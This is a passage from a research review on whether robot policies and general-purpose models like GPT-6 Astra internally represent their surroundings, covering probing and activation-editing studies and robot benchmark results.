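V-JEPA 2-AC and DreamZero make predictions because researchers trained them to. Developers train most other robot policies only to choose actions, and researchers disagree about whether such a network still forms a representation of the robot's surroundings. The theorem about general agents can't settle this, because it concerns only an agent's choices. But researchers can record every number a network computes and change those numbers while the robot is moving.

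### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. They ran OpenVLA in a simulator on ten tasks, each of which was to put a black bowl on a plate, and recorded the activations of 33 layers at every step. Each layer gave a list h of 4,096 numbers. The simulator supplied the true answers to questions such as whether the bowl was in the gripper. For one such question, the probe's answer is

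ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the network itself unchanged. The researchers tested the probes on whole episodes that they had kept out of the training, because neighbouring frames of the same episode are nearly identical.

The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers excluded only facts that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the frames. If a fact was true in 95% of frames, a probe that always output "true" would be 95% accurate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes varied too little. Only the two bowls changed places between tasks, and the robot always moved a bowl to the plate.

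A probe may also recover information that was already easy to read in the network's input. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network or on the raw inputs. Only an improvement over these controls is evidence that training produced the representation.

To test whether the network uses its information about the scene, researchers can erase that information, change it or insert activations from another episode. Any large edit might disrupt the network, so they should compare the results with those of random edits of the same size.

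If an edit makes an arm reach further left, the network may now represent the cup as further left, or the edit may only be pushing the output that way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that separates these explanations in language models. The researchers trained models to track a state that changes by known rules, then altered the models' internal record of it without changing the visible text. The models applied the next operation to the altered state, and when that operation was changed, their answers changed correctly.

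A similar test would work for a robot. Suppose the hand is 10 cm to the left of a cup, and we shift the cup's position encoded in the network 5 cm to the left. If the network uses this encoded position to compute its movement, the hand should move 5 cm to the right instead of 10.

### Othello, Manhattan and the planets

The best-known early evidence came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate below 2%, against about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers edited the network's activations to change a disc's colour, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when that board could never occur in a real game.

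Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in ordinary language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they gave Llama 2 models the names of places and used probes to recover each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes' predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates. A network can evidently learn roughly where places are from text, but recovering the coordinates with a probe is weaker evidence that the network uses them than Othello-GPT's response to the edited boards.

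*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, showed that a network can predict well with a much less coherent representation. The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns that the networks proposed were legal, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. Networks trained on random routes did better, perhaps because those routes covered more varied situations.

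In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

These results are compatible with those from Othello. A network can apparently manage with a patchwork of local rules as long as its tests resemble its training data. Relying on such rules is a serious limitation for a robot, which may have to work in a kitchen unlike any in its training.

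### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to walk to a given point in digital replicas of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensors, only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. At each step, they could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° or stop. The policy was an ordinary recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from one step to the next. The researchers rewarded progress towards the goal and gave the network no map or mapping task.

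In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95% of attempts, often by following walls. Without memory they almost never succeeded, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or about 89 metres of walking. A linear probe could also detect from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy against 50% for guessing. The agents had no collision sensor, but an agent that tries to move forward and stays in place has probably hit something.

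To find out whether the memory contained a map, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it on the same trip. They scored each agent's efficiency on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest path. The second agent scored 85, up from the first agent's 63. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points less than those with a copied one, so the memory accounted for only part of the gain. Giving a second agent an untrained network's memory of the same trip was no better than giving it an empty one.

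The copied memory was equally useful for the return trip, and it let the second agent skip the first one's detours. But the researchers had trained the second agents to use these memories, so the experiment shows that the memories contained useful spatial information, not that the original agents used it in the same way. An agent performed worse when the researchers shortened its own memory, which is more direct evidence that it used that memory.

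Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings from an untrained network's memory. The drawn plans were rough, but training had clearly improved them.

Not every agent formed a map. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest paths there and never succeeded in a new house. They also found no conclusive evidence of a map in the memory of agents with a depth camera, and they suspect the camera allowed simpler solutions. This fits Brooks's view that an agent needs to remember less if it can look again.

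### What walking robots encode about the ground

Some robots walk over rough ground without cameras, using only the sensors in their joints and a motion sensor in the body. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot to do this from a history of its sensor readings. When a front foot caught on a 16.8 cm step, the robot lifted the foot up to 22.5 cm, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground, although nobody had programmed this reflex. A decoder trained on one of the network's layers could also recover the shape of the ground and whether the feet were touching it. However, the network had learned to imitate a teacher policy that had exact information about the terrain, so this isn't evidence that such a representation forms without such a teacher.

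*SleepWalking* (2026) describes another blind walking policy, which was trained to reconstruct the terrain as well as to walk. Probes trained on the layer just before the output accounted for 54% of the variation in the true heights of the ground, but 92% of the variation in the policy's own reconstruction. A blind robot learns about the ground only after touching it, so its estimate can be out of date even when the network encodes that estimate clearly.

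Some evidence suggests that terrain information can appear in a network without special training. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), a humanoid walked on six kinds of terrain, and a plot of its network's activations showed six separate clusters. The paper describes the clusters as a by-product of learning to walk. But different terrain produces different sensor readings, so the clusters could reflect those readings rather than an estimate of the ground.

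The best causal test comes from *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026). A four-legged robot without cameras walks into a dead end in a maze, backs out and returns to the junction, where it must choose the other branch. A recurrent network summarizes the robot's past contacts as 32 numbers. The part of the policy that chooses a direction receives only these numbers and the current navigation readings, so the researchers could change this memory without disturbing the robot's balance.

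The researchers compared 100 pairs of simulated episodes in which the robot stood at the junction with the same position and velocity but a different history. With its own memory, the robot chose the open branch in every pair. When the researchers cleared the memory, it chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they replaced the memory with the one from the other episode, the robot always walked into the blocked branch.

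In 60% of the trials with a replaced memory, the robot still reached the goal, because hitting the wall corrected the memory and the robot then turned round. The edit therefore gave the robot a false record that it first acted on and then revised, rather than just pushing it to one side. The experiment closely matches Nayebi's argument about the closed cupboard, in which two situations look the same and an agent can tell them apart only by memory.

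Feng and colleagues also trained this memory directly, to match a teacher's summary of a map showing the walls the robot had touched and the ground it had covered. They trained another, ordinary recurrent network only to copy the teacher's actions. In simulation, this network chose the open branch 93% of the time in simple mazes, but it escaped from only 57% of the longer dead ends, compared with 95% for the network with the trained memory. On a real robot, it succeeded in 33% of 30 trials, while the network with the trained memory succeeded in 87% of 30. Some memory of the blocked route therefore developed without direct training, but it was much less reliable than the trained memory.

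Giving the teacher a map that also included walls the robot had never touched reduced the share of correct choices in the simple mazes from 100% to 81%. The robot had no way to learn about those walls from its sensors.

### Reading the activations of VLAs

Most VLAs have no memory, so the question is how much they infer about the scene in view. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four VLAs to recover the position of the robot's hand. The probes' R² scores were between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

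Three of the four VLAs receive measurements of the arm's configuration as input, so it isn't surprising that probes found the hand's position. OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, which makes its score of at least 0.81 more informative. But Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report a probe's score on an untrained network, and a probe might locate a large, visible arm fairly well from random features of the image. Finding the position of the robot's own hand is also little evidence that the network represents the cup.

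In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that OpenVLA predicts future changes in what it sees. They trained probes to predict, from the model's activations at one moment, how its encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. On test data, R² was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps. Probes that received only the encoded image always did worse. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of this ability.

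The activations evidently contain information about the future, but this doesn't require a world model. OpenVLA computes the arm's next movement in the same layers. If the activations encode "move left", a probe can learn that the arm will soon appear further left, even if the network has predicted nothing about the scene. The encoded image alone doesn't contain this information, which could explain why probes did worse with it. A world model would also have to predict what would happen if the arm moved right instead. Molinari and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so they couldn't test whether OpenVLA uses the information the probes found.

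A network can encode information that has little effect on what it does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five vision-language-action models (VLAs) altered instructions, such as an empty one or one telling the robot not to do the task. A probe on the late layers could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

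The instruction did affect behaviour when the scene allowed several goals. With an empty instruction, a version of OpenVLA succeeded in 96% of trials on tasks where the objects made the goal clear, but in only 12% on tasks where the same scene allowed more than one goal. A probe trained on both kinds of task would not have revealed this difference.

### Editing the activations of VLAs

Buurmeijer and colleagues also used their probes to change what robots did. If a probe's reading is ŷ = w · x + b, the smallest change to the activations x that turns the reading into a chosen value c is

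u = (c − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

For example, if the probe indicates that the robot will lift a bowl by 25 cm and the limit is 10 cm, the edit lowers the reading by 15 cm. The reading is then correct by construction, but the robot may not behave accordingly. The researchers therefore tested edits to π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm:

| Desired behaviour | Unedited | With a changed instruction | With edited activations |
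|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana instead of a fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl instead of a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The edits clearly affected behaviour, but they changed choices the robot was about to make, and a network can encode a choice without representing much of the scene. The same limitation applies to *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), in which a controller edited a VLA's activations to adjust the arm's height and speed as it moved. The robot still completed about three-quarters of its tasks.

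*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to testing a representation of the scene. The researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2, an open VLA, to pick up one of them. They then edited its activations at three places in the network to redirect it to the other object, without changing the image or the instruction:

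- In an early layer, they edited the activations for the object's name, which affect what the robot looks for.
- In a middle layer, they edited the activations for parts of the camera image, which affect where each object appears to be.
- In a late layer, they edited the activations from which the network computes its movement, which encode the target's position.

All three edits redirected the planned movement in the 52 test scenes. In the late layer, changing one group of three numbers had almost the same effect as copying in the activations from a run aimed at the other object. The middle-layer edit is the most relevant here because it changed the network's encoding of the scene, and the planned movement changed to match. But the researchers tested the middle and late edits only on the first planned movement, which the robot did not carry out. Exchanging two objects at opposite ends of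 a table is also a coarser test than moving one by 5 cm.

The edit to the object's name was tested on a moving robot, with the objects and a basket in random positions. In all 60 trials, the robot went for the object that the instruction hadn't named, and in 56 it put that object in the basket. The edit contained no information about where the object was, so the network must have located it from the camera images.

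Grant and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot had a different scene in view and a different instruction. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm after recording. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or picked up whatever was there. Random edits to the activations of the same size had almost no such effect.

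The researchers conclude that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed positions on the table, not a general concept of the task. The experiment supports this only for the layers whose activations they replaced, which are two of the last in the 18-layer component that generates movements. By that stage, the network has probably already converted the object's position into a movement, so inserting the old activations would replay the old movement. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so earlier layers must have registered the change.

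Other evidence suggests that these representations work only within narrow limits. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a small change in the objects' positions cut the success rate of OpenVLA and an earlier version of π0.5 to zero, and that of π0.5 itself to 38% at most. Developers had trained these VLAs further on a simulated benchmark, where they normally succeed in more than 90% of trials. Like the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes, the VLAs may have learned rules that work only close to their training data. MolmoAct2's success with objects in random positions suggests that not all VLAs have this limitation.

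VLAs also encode some events. The study of MolmoAct2 describes a group of activations in π0.5 that becomes active when the gripper misses an object, the kind of state Baker and colleagues suggest looking for when a hand closes on empty air. The researchers used these activations to find moments of recovery in the training data, then retrained the model without learning from those moments, which made up 1.4% of the data. When they closed the gripper before it had reached an object, the retrained robot took several times as long to reopen it, though it could still do ordinary tasks. This links the activations to the data that taught the robot to recover, but the researchers didn't edit the activations themselves, so it doesn't show that the robot needs them to recover.

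Researchers are starting to edit world action models too. *RoboIRS* (2026) applies the method to π0.5 and to a world action model called Cosmos Policy, to help robots cope when a scene looks different from their training data. Because Cosmos Policy's training includes predicting the future, researchers could edit one of its predictions and observe whether the action changes too.

### The models that outsiders can't examine

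All these experiments require access to a network's activations. OpenAI lets customers use GPT-6 Astra but doesn't release its weights, so outside researchers can't probe or edit it unless OpenAI gives them special access. The best evidence about what happens inside robot policies therefore comes from smaller, open networks.

Those results may not apply to Astra. The VLAs that failed when objects moved were fine-tuned on a narrow set of robot demonstrations. Astra writes new coordinates for each scene, so it is less likely to repeat a stored movement, unless its training included many similar demonstrations. Its harness may also give it a memory.

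Researchers could get closer to an answer by connecting an open general-purpose model to the same kind of harness. Such a model writes its movements as numbers, so they could easily check whether editing a cup's encoded position shifted the target by the same distance.

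## What robots driven by general-purpose models have done

Outsiders can't record GPT-6 Astra's activations, so they have to infer what it represents from the behavior of the robots it controls. Several groups have run such tests since September 2026. Astra does very well at some tasks and fails almost completely at others that people would consider similar. These contrasts are informative because the tasks differ in whether success depends only on locating objects or also on how the objects behave when the robot touches them.

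### Rigid objects on a table

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team tested each method on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark with a single arm. Each method had five trials at each of ten tasks, most of which involved picking up the right object and putting it in the right place. Under direct control, Astra wrote a target for the hand, the arm moved for one to five short steps, and Astra then received new images. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials.

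Three learned robot policies did much worse. The VLA π0.5 and the world action model Cosmos3-Nano-Policy each succeeded in 18 trials, and DreamZero, another world action model, succeeded in 17. All three had learned from recordings of real arms, but RoboLab includes no demonstrations of its own tasks. Training to predict future video evidently gave the world action models no advantage over π0.5 here.

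Astra's result is good evidence for a world representation. The tasks involved different objects and destinations, and Astra had to turn positions in flat images into coordinates accurate enough to grip the objects. It is hard to see how it could do this 49 times without some internal state that encoded those positions and determined its movements. But the result is only weak evidence for a world model. A block stays where it is until the robot touches it, and new images arrive after at most five steps and show whether the hand is getting closer. A policy that keeps reducing the visible distance between the hand and the block could succeed without predicting anything.

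The score may also overstate Astra's ability on RoboLab as a whole. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes its success there as moderate, though higher than other methods', which suggests that the Galbot Team's ten tasks were among the easier ones. On real arms, Zhou and colleagues found Astra reliable at basic pick-and-place, but across all their real tasks it succeeded only 40% of the time, and it failed completely at some.

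### Finding the way through a house

Navigation is a better test of whether a robot keeps track of things it can no longer see. The Galbot Team put Astra in simulated houses with one forward-facing camera and no map or position readings. With written directions, it reached the goal in 46 of 50 trials on one dataset and 39 of 50 on another. With only the name of an object to find, it succeeded in 41 of 50 on one dataset and 28 of 50 on another. It beat every specialized navigation policy in the comparison.

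The benchmark also scores efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counting failures as zero. The average efficiency of successful trips (that score divided by the success rate) was about 84% on both datasets with directions, but 53% and 40% when Astra had to search. At 40%, a typical successful search was about two and a half times as long as the shortest path.

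Astra's detours alone don't show that it lacks a lasting map of the rooms it has visited. A robot without such a map would make them, and the Galbot Team saw Astra fail to use its search history to change course. But no robot can take the shortest path to an object without knowing where the object is. LightNav-0, the specialized policy that found the most objects, was about as inefficient on its successful searches, at 57% and 42%.

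### Supervising another policy

RoboDojo is a harder benchmark that uses a simulated two-armed robot. The Galbot Team chose ten of its tasks, including six from the group on which π0.5 does worst. Astra completed 13 of 50 trials by itself. Under assisted control, in which Astra reviewed the movements that π0.5 proposed, the pair completed 24, and π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps. Published results for π0.5 alone correspond to about 8 of 50.

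The partial-credit scores, out of 100, show how differently the two models perform:

| Task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects | 25 | 100 | 71 |
| Classify by a verbal instruction | 1 | 60 | 38 |
| Fold clothes | 29 | 40 | 100 |
| Build a tower | 38 | 12 | 64 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 80 | 36 | 100 |

Astra does best alone when the hard part is deciding which object goes where. For the tower and the bottles, it benefits from the movements that π0.5 learned from demonstrations.

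When Astra reviews a proposed movement, it has to judge where the movement would lead before the robot makes it, which seems to require prediction. In one disk-stacking trial, π0.5 proposed to let go of a disk that was still above the stack. Astra first lowered the disk until it touched the stack, then let π0.5 open the hand. Astra may have predicted that the disk would fall, but a rule such as "release only after contact" would produce the same behaviour.

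In an experiment in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra improved π0.5's success rate on RoboDojo only when it checked π0.5's movements. The rate was 6.9% for π0.5 alone and 5.8% when Astra only set subgoals. It rose to 23.6% when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement. This gain might come from checking the scene more often rather than from foresight, but the rate was 25.8% when Astra reviewed four movements at a time, and so intervened less often. That counts a little in favour of the idea that Astra can judge where a short series of movements will lead.

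Supervision can also make performance worse. In July, Anthropic found that a VLA did worse when a general-purpose model supervised it than it did alone, although the drop was small with the best supervisors. In one of the Galbot Team's kitchen tasks, involving a coffee mug, π0.5 alone succeeded in three of five trials, while Astra failed all five trials with π0.5's help and all five without it.

On ten tasks with simulated dexterous hands, Astra alone averaged 16.6 points out of 100, π0.5 alone averaged 44.2, and the two together averaged 61.6. Astra supplied only 12% of the steps in the combined runs, mostly to deal with missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements. When it worked alone, it often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. So the combined score is evidence that Astra can recognize many errors and redirect a hand, but not that it can work out how to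 grasp an object.

### Why success after many attempts is weaker evidence

The highest scores come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which tested Astra on twelve benchmarks in October. Where a benchmark had training demonstrations, Astra first used them to write a "knowledge package" for each task. The packages typically contained instructions, example movements, reference pictures and small programs. The researchers froze each package before testing and started every trial in a new session. They let most trials run for up to ten times the normal number of steps.

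With both kinds of help, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of trials on RoboDojo, 87.3% on DexJoCo, a benchmark for dexterous hands, and more than 95% on several other benchmarks. The packages alone raised success within the normal limit from 70.8% to 90.8% on four humanoid tasks.

A package lets Astra adapt a movement that someone else has already found. In one task with dexterous hands, Astra reused a demonstrated two-handed hold on a ball after correcting for a 4–5 cm difference in workspace height. The correction is evidence that Astra represented the height of the new scene, but the demonstrator had worked out how to support the ball. On RoboDojo, Astra did worst in the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own.

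The extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo, which implies a rate of about 27% within the normal limit. Suppose a robot has a 27% chance of success in each attempt of normal length, learns nothing from its failures, and can always start again. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

Under these favourable assumptions, repetition alone could therefore produce more than the observed 82%. The figure for blind repetition would be lower in practice, because real tasks differ in difficulty and some failures are permanent. But a rise from 27% to 82% doesn't by itself require any prediction.

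Repeated attempts also give the robot the information that a prediction would have provided. If a hand misses a cup by 8 cm, the next image shows the miss. A robot that halves the remaining error with each correction will be within half a centimetre after four corrections, and it needs to know only the direction and rough size of the error. When a robot succeeds on the first try, it must have made a suitable movement before it could see the result. That doesn't prove that it predicted the result, because a well-trained reaction can also succeed, but it does rule out trial and error within that attempt.

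Williams describes the most famous demonstration of Astra on a robot. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with a set of paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were "astonishingly good" after five attempts. Astra could see what its strokes had produced after each painting, so the demonstration is better evidence that it can learn from results than that it can predict them.

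Some of Astra's corrections go beyond repeating the same action. When folding a pair of glasses, it switched to a sideways approach, tested its grip with a small, low-risk lift, and succeeded after the normal limit had passed. In a pouring task, however, the cup tipped over early and spilled its liquid. Astra stood the cup up and kept pouring, but it could no longer succeed, however many steps remained.

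Astra might have succeeded with more time in some of the 37 RoboDojo trials that it failed in the Galbot Team's test, so failures within the normal limit are weak evidence that it lacks a world model. Extra attempts are less useful on a physical robot, where contact can trigger a protective stop and motors can overheat. They also take time. In a simulated household built for *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the clock kept running while Astra computed.

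### Contact, cloth and fingers

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested Astra on eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits, camera positions and sometimes advice on where to grip. Trials normally lasted up to an hour, and a person judged the outcome.

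| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Fold cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigate and search, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Insert a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, but chance can't easily explain the result for plugs. A robot with a 25% success rate would fail 11 times in a row only about 4% of the time. Other evaluations found the same weakness. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general-purpose models all did worse than a specialized policy on simulated tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

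The result may mean that Astra represents where objects are but can't predict what happens when they touch. Small errors in judging position could also explain it, as they could for the puzzle piece that Astra rarely fitted into its slot. Cameras also reveal little about force, so a robot without touch sensors may see no change when a plug catches on the edge of a socket. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra can use touch readings to correct its movements, so researchers could repeat the plug trials with these readings to see how much difference they make.

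Zhou and colleagues also built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, on which Astra, without demonstrations, succeeded in only 11.1% of trials. The instructions are simple, but the robot has to align objects precisely, turn them while moving them, and anticipate the physical consequences of its movements. Poor prediction could explain the low score, but so could difficulty with precise alignment or coordinated movement.

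The Galbot Team's tests of in-hand rotation separate some of these difficulties. Each trial began with a block or cylinder already in a simulated hand, and the fingers had to keep turning it. Astra and a policy trained on this task by reinforcement learning both kept hold of the block in all five trials. But the block was within about 6° of its target angle for only 4.4% of steps under Astra, compared with 63.5% under the trained policy. With a cylinder, the figures were 0.5% and 76.9%.

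To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and move while the others support it. Astra rarely changed which fingers were in contact, so the object stayed secure but turned too slowly. This could mean that Astra can't predict which fingers will support the object after one lets go. But the trained policy did much better without any explicit search over predicted outcomes, so learned reactions may be enough for this task.

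The form of the commands may also be part of the problem. Astra had to command 22 finger joints, and it seems to handle joint commands badly. On RoboDojo, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra's success rate was 15.6% when it wrote hand positions and 9.7% when it wrote joint angles. The scenes and tasks were the same, so the difference must come from converting an intended movement into joint angles. On real dexterous hands, Astra failed all three grasping attempts, then succeeded in all three after people wrote some basic grasps for it to use.

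Walking showed this problem even more clearly. Knowing what a leg will do when it hits the ground is of little use to a model that can't specify a coherent step. For each half-second of movement, Astra had to supply 1,625 consistent numbers describing a humanoid's posture and speed, which a trained controller then followed. It never reached the goal in five attempts at one obstacle course, and its best, the fifth, ended 6.5 m away. A specialized planner finished the same course in 13 seconds.

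### What the cameras don't show

Some of Astra's failures come from judging the physical state of a scene by how it looks. In a RoboDojo task that required hanging a mug on a peg, the mug's handle overlapped the peg in the head camera's view, and Astra treated the mug as hung without confirming that the peg went through the handle. The mug ended up on the table. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to pass a carton from one hand to the other. Astra sometimes treated the carton as firmly held while the table or the other hand was still supporting its weight.

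In both cases, Astra needed a fact that it couldn't determine from the image. A robot can often obtain such facts by acting and watching the result. For instance, it can lift the carton slightly and check that the whole carton rises with the hand. The Galbot Team added this check to Astra's written instructions. Even so, when the team retested a fixed procedure on three scenes where the handover had worked before, only two passed both the benchmark's test and an extra check that the hand was holding the carton.

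A robot can also move its camera. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes two attempts to put a flower in a vase. In both, the hand held the stem from above, so the camera on its wrist had no view of the vase's mouth. Astra dropped the flower beside the vase when using a robot with one arm. When using a robot with two arms, it moved the free arm until the camera on that wrist showed the mouth, then inserted the stem.

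This is some of the best evidence that Astra uses more than the current image. To look for the mouth of the vase, it had to represent something relevant that was out of view. Demonstrations probably didn't teach it to do this, because a person steering a robot usually watches the scene directly and doesn't need to move the robot's cameras. Astra may have predicted which camera position would reveal the mouth, which would require a small world model. But it could also have moved the arm gradually until the mouth appeared, and comparing two attempts on different robots can't show which it did.

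The behaviour also fits Brooks's advice to sense the world instead of modelling it. But fixed rules controlled his robots' sensors, while Astra chose what to look at based on what it was trying to do next.

### The models released in November

Newer models have already made some of these results out of date. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which followed an October test on physical robot arms, tested models by having them control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

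GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor belt delivered. Every model completed the navigation task in every episode. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

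The difference between rigid and soft objects doesn't fully explain these results. A dish is rigid, and fitting a part fully onto a cart requires contact and alignment, much as inserting a plug does. The practice episodes may explain part of the difference, because a model could use them to measure how the robot and the part behaved and record what worked. If so, the perfect score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn how a particular setup responds rather than only react to images in a fixed way, though some of what it learned may have been in the code it wrote.

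Ember-0 is a test on real two-armed robots by XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. XDOF runs 16 tasks, with 30 trials each, on six identical workstations. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The success rate rose most for picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid trials. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without touch sensors, so the lack of them can't have been the only obstacle for the earlier models. It is difficult to predict how a T-shirt will change shape when pulled, but a robot can look at the result and pull again. It can therefore correct a bad pull, whereas in some other tasks one mistake is final. 量子位 doesn't state how many times GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded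 at either task.

Two other tasks in Ember-0 are better suited to testing prediction. In one, the robot pulls a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. In the other, it tilts a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. Both require it to move one object by moving another, and a ball that misses the bowl may be hard to recover. 量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra improved at these tasks but gives no figures. First-try success rates, measured while varying the ball's weight or the towel's friction between trials, would be more informative than the overall average.

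Playground, which evaluates robot models, combined results from many benchmarks into an index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of outscoring a rival on these tasks rose 21-fold. On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, the best general-purpose model still fully completes only about one in ten.

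Playground also compared how well the models control robots with how well they code. The two skills usually rise together, as one would expect if skill with robots were a by-product of general ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher on the index than its coding results predict, so its odds of beating a rival are about nine times as high as predicted. Accounting for general intelligence as well only reduces the gap to 362 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better than an earlier Gemini 4 model at coding but only slightly better with robots.

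Playground believes that laboratories now train their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges public results can't show what causes the gap. Extra training in spatial reasoning might have a similar effect. If Playground is right, the November results are weaker evidence than September's that a model can learn enough about the physical world from text, images and code. They would also suggest that training aimed at robots can quickly improve how a general-purpose model handles contact and cloth, without a separate robot policy.

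## Whether the state of the world is kept in the model or outside it

Because GPT-6.2 Astra could keep notes and code from its practice with the humanoid, its perfect scores can't show how much of each task was stored in the network. The same doubt applies to most robots that general-purpose models control. A robot has to keep track of a cup somehow, but it could do so with the model, a file of notes, a program, a trained controller beneath the model, or a camera that takes a new picture every few seconds.

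The answer matters differently to each of the four views. If robots keep track of the world mainly through fresh images, Brooks's advice to look again applies to far more than his own robots. The theorems about general agents apply either way, because they concern the agent as a whole. Benchmark designers often treat the agent as a whole too. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the model and its harness together as one system.

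The claim that language models already represent enough of the world depends on the language model itself working out where things are. The claim isn't weakened if the model then writes the answer in a file, but it is weakened if a policy trained on robot data does the tracking. For LeCun's view, the important cases are those in which something changes while no camera is pointing at it, because a record of earlier observations won't include the change.

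### Does a notes file count as internal?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he relies on it the way other people rely on what they remember.

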